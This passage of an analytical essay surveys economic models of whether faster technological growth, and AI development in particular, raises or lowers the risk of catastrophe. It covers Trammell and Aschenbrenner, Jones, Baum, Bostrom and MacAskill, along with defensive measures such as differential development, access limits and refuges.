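The acceleration result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with the passage of time, however fast technology moves. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + *t*)⁻², where *t* is time. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)ᵏ, the hazard is proportional to:

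(1 + *t*)ᵏ × (1 + *t*)⁻² = (1 + *t*)ᵏ⁻²

The sum of such a hazard over all time is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which requires *k* to be less than 1. The table measures time in centuries and multiplies the hazard by 0.1 so that the slower society's cumulative risk is still 0.2.

| Technology grows as | Hazard rate | Survival after 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + *t*)^0.5 | 0.1 × (1 + *t*)^−1.5 | 84% | 82% |
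| (1 + *t*)^1.5 | 0.1 × (1 + *t*)^−0.5 | 16% | 0% |

Both societies grow safer with every century. The faster one is doomed because its technology outruns protections that it cannot hurry.

Some kinds of safety plausibly take time to develop. Rival governments may need decades to learn to trust each other, and people may have to live with a technology for years before they understand how it fails. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, expanding a new technology slowly gives people time to learn whether it is harmful and to write laws or find technical remedies. The model can also include harms that become harder to remedy once the technology is widely used, which makes the early period of small-scale use especially valuable.

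Riceissa raised two related arguments about AI. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives safety work more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power than work on safe AI does. If he is right, economic growth speeds up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

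Safety can also depend on growth rather than on the passage of time. If a planner chooses safety spending as in the wealth-and-safety model, acceleration helps more than the simple formula implies. People who expect to be richer have a more valuable future to protect, so they accept less risk today. Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether safety depends more on spending or on time.

### Risk from the steps themselves

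In a 2016 model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, Charles Jones compares research to Russian roulette. In the model, each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe and the world is safe between discoveries, so the total risk from a given set of technologies doesn't depend on how fast people develop them. If ten technologies each carry a 1% risk, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, whether people develop them over a decade or a millennium.

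Stopping development does lower total risk. A society that develops only five of the ten technologies has a 95% chance of survival. In Jones's model, the planner eventually stops if extra consumption loses value quickly enough, because the next discovery would add little to lives that are already good and would put all of them at risk. Jones applied the same idea to AI in 2024.

Roulette assumes that each step is equally dangerous however many people take at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this by making the hazard rate proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). Since crossing a given range of technology takes less time at higher speed, the total transition risk is proportional to:

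speed^ζ / speed = speed^(ζ−1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect total risk, as in roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles total risk, so simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence. This could happen if two accidents at once would overwhelm the people responding to them, or if the result of one experiment would have shown how to make the next one safer. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts total risk by 29%.

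A good planner would respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety. In the simulation, this spending begins about 25 years from now. Until then, acceleration lowers transition risk only if ζ is below 1. After that, with the values used in the simulation, it lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 5.

The generous cut-off of 5 also depends on the convenient assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their model is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

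### The safest speed

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that a general acceleration lowers the risk of catastrophe, except when policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous. In the December 2025 version, they ask instead which growth rate minimises risk. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it people do not have to choose between higher consumption and survival.

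According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, if simultaneous experiments add danger, faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk. The best speed may therefore be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A small calculation shows where the best speed lies. Suppose that crossing the next stretch of technology at the present speed would bring a state risk of *S* and a transition risk of *R*, and that ζ is 2. At *s* times the present speed, the total is:

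*S*/*s* + *R* × *s*

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at *s* = √(*S*/*R*).

| Speed | Total risk if *S* = 0.08 and *R* = 0.02 | Total risk if *S* = 0.02 and *R* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 0.325 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Present speed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Four times | 0.10 | 0.325 |

The safest speed is positive in both columns, but it is twice the present speed in one and half the present speed in the other. A government therefore can't decide whether to speed up or slow down just from knowing that the safest speed is above zero. In general, speeding up from the present speed lowers total risk only if *S* is greater than (ζ − 1) × *R*.

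The first column uses Trammell's guess that existing dangers make up 80% of today's hazard. The coming period may be closer to the second column, because AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years, and much of that could be transition risk. Nobody has measured the split or ζ, so the claim that the safest rate is high depends mostly on judgement.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to proposals for slowing AI development. It uses a scenario whose numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way.

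Slowing down by itself adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, but safety research during those months can lower both. In Gan's scenario, the hazard halves every 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety.

A company that waits also loses less time than one might expect, because computing power quadruples each year. If it starts a year late, it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Under one such plan, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

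Whether faster development lowers total risk depends on how productive safety research is. The monthly risk can stay below a set ceiling, with no milestone delayed by more than a year, only if the productivity of safety research is at least 57% of Gan's central figure.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the same risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability.

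### Rivals instead of a planner

Another reply to leopold's post quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world. He calls this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argues that a world that decided this way would have no nuclear arsenals and would spend far more on renewable energy research and on making AI safe. It would also have prepared for new coronaviruses after the SARS outbreak and stopped COVID-19 early.

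Real countries arm against their rivals and leave others to pay for safety, however rich they become. Shulman thinks they could have both high consumption and very low risk if they solved these problems, and that the level of consumption isn't the most important factor if they don't.

The objection doesn't affect the exposure calculation, which involves no planner. But it weakens the main reason to expect the danger to fall, and if the danger doesn't fall, acceleration can't bring a safer future closer. If trust between rivals grows only with time, their situation also resembles the fixed-calendar case, where faster development does harm.

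Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal. They also warn against reading their result as a case against regulation, because one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Faster science and engineered viruses

A funder deciding whether to speed up science has to weigh the danger against better health and higher incomes. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy then assumes that science will soon let more people engineer deadly viruses, which causes a sudden jump in the yearly danger. Faster science brings both the benefits and the jump in danger sooner.

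The forecasts of danger come from a tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that a pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Pathogen and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
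|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Superforecasters in one tournament thought an engineered pandemic was half as likely as a natural one by 2030, but slightly more likely than a natural one by 2100. The tournament awards prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, so the forecasters had much weaker incentives to be accurate about later dates.

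If civilisation is certain to survive, science is still worth accelerating unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population a year, or roughly 12 million people at today's population. Both groups forecast death rates well below that.

The possibility of extinction changes the answer. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. By simple proportion, that threshold would be at least 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who thinks humanity could flourish for a million years might oppose faster science on either forecast.

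Such a person would also need a view about what ends the danger. Clancy notes that if science eventually provides the defences, it may be better to speed it up and spend less time in danger. But the defences might instead come from AI companies, which develop their systems largely outside academic science. A grant that sped up academic biology could then bring the weapons sooner but not the defences, leaving the world exposed for longer.

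## When a large upside justifies a risk of catastrophe

Someone who thinks faster science might lead to extinction has to decide how large a benefit would justify that risk. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and had a disease that the money could cure might reasonably play.

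In Baum's *great downside dilemma*, a civilisation must decide whether to do something that would greatly improve human life if it succeeded but might destroy the civilisation if it failed.

### The cost of refusing

Whether a catastrophic risk is worth taking depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains, has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes without AGI, and AGI would remove those dangers, then launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

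Baum's other main example is a form of geoengineering that cools the earth by putting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise quickly while the survivors were still recovering from the first disaster. Baum cites a risk analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year. Over two centuries of geoengineering, the chance of at least one such war would be between 18% and 87%.

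Baum thinks civilisation could plausibly endure the worst of ordinary global warming but collapse under such a sudden rise. If so, it should refuse geoengineering, however painful the warming. But in some warming scenarios, across much of the world's land, heat and humidity would at times kill anyone without air conditioning. In that case, refusing might be the greater risk. In 2014 Baum saw no good answer, and he thought the decision could wait.

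### Growth against a one-time risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. If they refuse AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year. If they accept it, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows much faster. In the extreme case, which Jones calls a singularity, consumption immediately becomes infinite.

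The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The calculation for a singularity is short when γ is 2:

1. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, or six times average consumption of about $40,000. If death scores 0 and today's consumption, *c*, is 1, a year's welfare is then 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7.
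2. Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, so 1 unit a year for ever is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units now.
3. If people accept AI and survive, they get 7 units a year, worth 7 × 50 = 350.
4. If they refuse, they fall short of 7 by 1/*c*. This shortfall shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, and discounting takes off another 2%, so it costs 1/0.04 = 25. Refusing is worth 350 − 25 = 325.
5. The two choices are equally good when (1 − δ) × 350 = 325, which makes δ about 7.1%.

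Even infinite wealth justifies at most a 7.1% risk of extinction, because people are already close to the ceiling and would get closer even without AI. The table gives Jones's limits for other cases. In two of them, AI also halves the death rate from ordinary causes, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity | Singularity, longer lives |
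|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper bound, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing.

Longer lives make so much difference because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. In the worked example, halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. Survival is then worth 7/0.015, or about 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 30%.

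In a second model, people can stop using AI at any time. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%.

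If the annual risk is 2% instead, the stopping point comes when a year of life is worth five times annual consumption. A typical American has already passed that point, so they should refuse from the start. But poorer people, like Baum's desperate gambler, have less to lose and more to gain. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the typical American, so that person should accept.

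### Why the limits differ so much

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their scenario, AI takes over decision-making and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

Their limit is far stricter than Jones's when γ is above 1. When γ is 1.5, their limit is 0.28%, but it would be about 16% if they kept their growth and discount rates and used Jones's estimate of the value of life.

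Most of the gap comes from how close people already are to the greatest possible welfare. Growiec and Prettner value a life at subsistence level the same as death, and their figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare, so even a perfect AI could add almost nothing. Jones estimates that they have 75%.

A ratio of 47,000 is hard to believe, because it means someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the ratio were 100, the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6%. Growiec and Prettner are right that a γ above 1 makes people much more cautious about trading survival for consumption, but their tiny percentages depend on the questionable ratio of 47,000.

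There are also reasons to set the limits lower than Jones does. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still have children.

γ may also not measure attitudes to extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that it describes how people spread their consumption over time, which may have little to do with how willing they are to risk the end of humanity. They also worry that a few political leaders or company executives with an unusual appetite for risk will decide for everyone.

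### Present people and future generations

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today. He thinks the choice resembles risky surgery for a fatal disease more than Russian roulette, because everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They could then expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if:

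(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it increases expected years of life at any risk of catastrophe below 97%. If people discount future years at 3% and face a constant yearly chance of death, 40 years of life expectancy is worth about 18 years now and 1,400 is worth about 33, so the limit falls to about 44%. Without discounting, the limit would be one in three if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

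Bostrom offers this as a partial moral view. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he set aside the perspective that also counts people who might exist in the future.

That perspective can reverse the answer. In Jones's example with γ at 2, suppose a planner counts every generation equally and expects a stable population to survive for a million years if it refuses the gamble. Infinite consumption now, instead of 2% growth, would add a total of 1/0.02 = 50 units of utility, or about seven years at the maximum of 7 units a year. The whole future is worth about 7 million units, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most one in 140,000.

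Longer lives seem to be an exception. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles their lifespans. This doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

But this assumes that nobody would ever live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same thing a century later, the gamble gains only one century of longer lives. Over a future of 10,000 years, the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 0.5%. So a planner who counts all generations can accept a large risk for a permanent benefit, but only a very small one for getting the same benefit sooner.

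The two perspectives also differ on waiting. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, that safety research cuts this risk by a twentieth each year, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until the launch. Waiting one year then lowers the launch risk by about 0.5 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of risk from other dangers.

A planner for all generations should therefore wait to launch until these two amounts become equal. This rule is similar to one in a model by Binder that Bostrom cites. Here the wait is about 33 years, and the launch risk falls to 2% by then. Waiting raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90% to about 95%.

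People alive today, however, would do better to launch at once. They have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year, while a year's delay makes the launch only half a percentage point safer. In Bostrom's more detailed calculations, it is often best for present people to wait, but usually for less than ten years.

### If survival is not enough

These calculations assume that people who survive will have good lives. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects the future to fall far short of the best possible even if humanity survives, and argues for work to improve it. In the earlier example, humanity had an 80% chance of survival, and a future in which it survived was worth 10% of the best possible, so the expected value of the future was 8% of the best possible.

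On these figures, permanently raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would offset a fall in the chance of survival from 80% to 64%, because 0.64 × 12.5% is also 8%. A technology that made survival certain would still do harm overall if it reduced the value of surviving futures below 8%. An AI system that protected everyone from extinction but locked in a dictator's values might do this.

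This weakens the idea that a small change in the chance of survival outweighs almost any other benefit. The idea holds for faster growth, which mostly brings wealth sooner, but not for a lasting improvement in how people use that wealth. It is hard to predict whether a technology will bring such an improvement, and MacAskill considers this kind of difficulty the strongest argument against his approach. He is confident only that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making survival more likely.

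MacAskill also relays Trammell's point that a world which only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Preventing extinction may therefore be worth less than it first appears.

Some futures in which humanity survives could be worse than extinction. Jones gives death a score of 0 and every life a positive score, and *The Economics of p(doom)* also rules out negative scores, so neither model allows for such a future.

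Suppose the gamble in the worked example also has a 1% chance of leading to a future with a score of −350, as bad as the best one is good. The acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 7.1% to about 5.1%. If that future is ten times as bad, people should refuse the gamble even if it carries no risk of extinction.

A factor of ten is plausible. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bad things deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as comparable good things. If one in ten surviving futures contained as much suffering as each of the others contained happiness, human survival would be slightly bad on average at a weight of ten and clearly good at a weight of four. MacAskill expects such futures to be less common than futures that waste opportunities. He suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

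A world that refused the gamble could also end in an outcome worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny, so the comparison should include that risk for both choices.

### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked researchers to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They answered the survey in October 2023, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses it as its benchmark for expert opinion.

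The median researcher gave a 10% chance of an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 9%.

The researchers disagreed with one another, and many were also uncertain themselves. Of all respondents, 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

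The 2023 survey is much weaker evidence that advancing technology widens the range of outcomes. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in a similar 2016 survey to 10% in 2023, while their median estimate for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. AI improved enormously in those seven years, yet the typical researcher gave less weight to the extremes.

The answers also don't establish how likely either extreme is. Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Other groups give very different answers to similar questions. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median member of a self-selected audience gave a chance of between 40% and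 60% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment.

People who agreed on the risk of extinction could still disagree about whether to take the gamble. Suppose the risk were 5%, the researchers' median estimate. On Jones's figures with γ at 2, that would be just low enough to accept for a singularity, but slightly too high for 10% growth. The mean estimate of 9% would be too high for both, unless AI also made lives much longer. Both estimates are far above Growiec and Prettner's central limit of 0.28%, which would rule out the gamble.

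The researchers also disagreed about speed. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% a faster one. The question about long-run outcomes covered only a future in which people build such machines. Deciding whether to build them would also require estimates for a future in which people don't, and those estimates could change the answer to Baum's dilemma as much as the risk from AI.

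## Preventing the worst outcomes while keeping the benefits

A society can sometimes improve the odds of a dangerous gamble before taking it. The best policies make the worst outcomes less likely while giving up little of the benefit from the best ones. The hypothetical advanced society had a 2% chance of extinction and an average welfare of 150. If it could replace extinction with an uneventful century that scored 100, its average would rise to 152. Going back to simple technology would also remove the 2% chance of extinction, but the average would fall to 100.

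Limits on access reduce the number of people who can try to misuse a dangerous technology, and better defences stop more of the attempts. Refuges and food reserves help people survive disasters rather than prevent them. Slowing a dangerous technology gives people more time to put all these measures in place.

### Building the defences first

*Differential development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in his 2002 paper on existential risks. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally. He later conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability. The proposal is compatible with that conjecture because people could still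 influence the order in which they obtain them.

Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that defence won't keep up by itself, because technology can produce new threats faster than institutions can coordinate the society-wide response that defence often requires. He wants advanced AI to increase what he calls "the supply of safety".

Nielsen thinks societies might be able to protect against disease the way they protect against fire. They make houses harder to burn, with better materials, building codes and alarms, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn houses down. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen repeats a half-serious observation, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common enough, a rich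 society might be able to protect all its buildings.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a related programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin favours technologies such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, which let people protect themselves without giving anyone power over others. He also argues that where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, communities can stay free without a strong ruler to protect them.

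Software security is a good test of these ideas. A tester runs a program on particular inputs, so an attacker can look for one that nobody tried. A formal proof covers every input of the kind it describes, but proofs have been slow to write, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to write proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

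In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks, a system has ten flaws, and the defender is safe only after finding all of them. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws without anyone finding them one by one.

The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points used for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a computer. They show that a program will not crash or misuse its memory, but the program could still give the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, rightly point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only what its specification describes. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

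The same abilities also help attackers. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so it thinks the standard defences are no longer enough. Defenders can use AI to find bugs too, but they then have to fix them. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, another Anthropic model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 91%. By 22 May 2026, the projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had reached the software. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to check and repair them, which is the lag Nielsen describes.

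### Telling protection from danger

A funder who wants to speed up protective technology has to recognise it in advance. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. A supporter of differential development would probably have wanted to speed up work on CFCs. Scientists discovered only in the 1970s that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

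In biology, the same knowledge may help protect people and help harm them. Nielsen gives the example of gene therapy, which doctors already deliver with modified viruses. To improve these treatments, researchers have to learn how a virus evades the immune system and what makes it kill or spread, which an attacker would also want to know.

A simple calculation shows how accurate the funder has to be. Suppose each protective technology does an amount of good *B* when it arrives sooner, each dangerous one does an amount of harm *H*, and a fraction *a* of the funder's choices are protective. The programme does more good than harm only if:

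*a* × *B* > (1 − *a*) × *H*

The funder has to be right more than half the time if *H* equals *B*, and more than 90% of the time if *H* is nine times *B*. Where a mistake could cause a catastrophe, even a funder with very good judgment might do better to leave some technologies alone.

Choosing which technologies to advance is much easier when they are hard to use for harm, as with air filters, diagnostic tests and proofs that a program will not crash. So differential development probably works best close to the finished product, although much of the danger may come from basic research.

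### Limiting access

Societies can also try to keep dangerous technology away from most people. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Nielsen writes that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to develop plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. They still couldn't have built one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments control fairly well.

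Restrictions on information are much easier to defeat. Evo 2, an AI model of biology from the Arc Institute, learned from the genomes of roughly 128,000 organisms. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data, and the model performs very badly at generating human viruses. But they also released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it is nearly certain that a user could restore the missing ability by training it on human viruses. Companies working on gene therapy have a good reason to do this. In a related experiment, a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on extra training that made a language model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic viruses.

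In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considers what might prevent a catastrophe if a dangerous technology needed no scarce material. Governments would have to stop individuals before they acted. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers look at anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of the world's economic output.

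Surveillance of individuals would not stop a government from starting a nuclear war, or make countries cut their emissions. For these dangers, Bostrom considers a form of global governance that could overrule any state. He does not recommend building either system immediately, and he acknowledges that even a surveillance system kept in reserve would create a risk of totalitarian rule. One safeguard he discusses is to have computers reveal only information relevant to a specific danger.

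The strongest objection is that a tyranny could become permanent. People have escaped tyrannies partly because other countries could shelter exiles, defeat the regime in war or show that another kind of society worked. Under a single world government, there would be no other countries to do these things, and constant surveillance would make rebellion much harder.

Suppose that surveillance and global governance cut the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 2%. If a future without either disaster is worth 1 and a permanent tyranny is worth *v*, the systems are worth having only if the extra chance of tyranny, *q*, satisfies:

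0.98 × [1 − *q*(1 − *v*)] > 0.90

| Value of a permanent tyranny (*v*) | Largest acceptable chance of tyranny (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (half as good as freedom) | 16% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 8% |
| −1 (as bad as freedom is good) | 4% |

Nobody can estimate *q* to within a few percentage points over a century, so we can't tell from the calculation whether Bostrom's remedies are worth the risk. It does show that they make sense only if the danger they prevent is large. If they cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.2%, the limits would be about a tenth as high. The case for building the remedies now is therefore weak, and it is weaker still for dangers that a narrower measure, such as control of plutonium, can handle.

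### Buffers

Defences and controls usually have to be designed for a particular threat, but buffers can help against threats nobody has foreseen. In the ruin formula, a buffer increases the starting distance from disaster.

Extinction requires a disaster to start, spread across the world and kill even the best protected people. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three chances halves the total. A treaty that halves the first therefore reduces the risk of extinction as much as a refuge that halves the last, but the treaty would also save the billions of people who would die outside the refuge.

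Islands have already served as refuges. In November 1918, a ship brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease.

The quarantine worked because the governor had heard about the influenza before it arrived. An engineered virus that spread for weeks without causing symptoms might arrive before anyone knew about it, so a refuge would need people living in isolation all the time. Several refuges are better than one, provided they don't share a weakness. If five refuges each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 3% when their failures are independent, but 50% when they depend on the same supplier and fail together. Refuges would not help much against a hostile AI that could search for survivors.

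Food reserves would help people survive a very large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, either of which could put enough dust or soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world. Global cereal stocks usually equal around 30% of a year's use. That would cover a 10% shortfall for three years, but a 90% shortfall for only four months. People could make the stocks last longer by eating grain that now goes to farm animals. For a severe disaster lasting several years, they would also need ways to produce food without much sunlight, and governments would have to keep trading with one another while their own citizens were hungry.

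Separating systems stops a failure in one from spreading to the rest, but it also stops working systems from backing up a failed one. The Texas electricity grid has few links to other grids, so a blackout elsewhere in the United States is unlikely to reach it. When a winter storm shut down many of the state's power stations in February 2021, Texas could import very little electricity, and more than 200 people died. Links that engineers can cut quickly allow some backup and some protection from spreading failures, but operators have to notice the trouble in time, and operators in Ohio failed to do so in the 2003 blackout.

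Apart from their cost, buffers take little away from the good outcomes. But they can encourage people to take greater risks. For example, a leader who expects to survive a nuclear war in a bunker may be more willing to start one.

### Slowing one technology

Slowing all technology differs from slowing only a dangerous one because it also delays the defences. Suppose a new way to make deadly viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 30, with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year in between.

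| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Everything at half speed | Year 20 | Year 60 | 40 | 18% |
| Everything at double speed | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 4.9% |
| Only the danger at half speed | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 4.9% |
| Only the defence at double speed | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 2.5% |

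Slowing everything nearly doubles the risk, while slowing only the dangerous technology roughly halves it and leaves every other invention on schedule. So someone can accept Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster growth in general and still want to slow one technology.

In the table, the danger and the defence are separate technologies. AI is a hard case because it might supply both. If the defence were a vaccine that only more advanced AI could design, slowing AI would also delay the vaccine.

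*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation. Amodei argues that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would give up great benefits, and he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

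His outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. He would block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

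Anthropic had already postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

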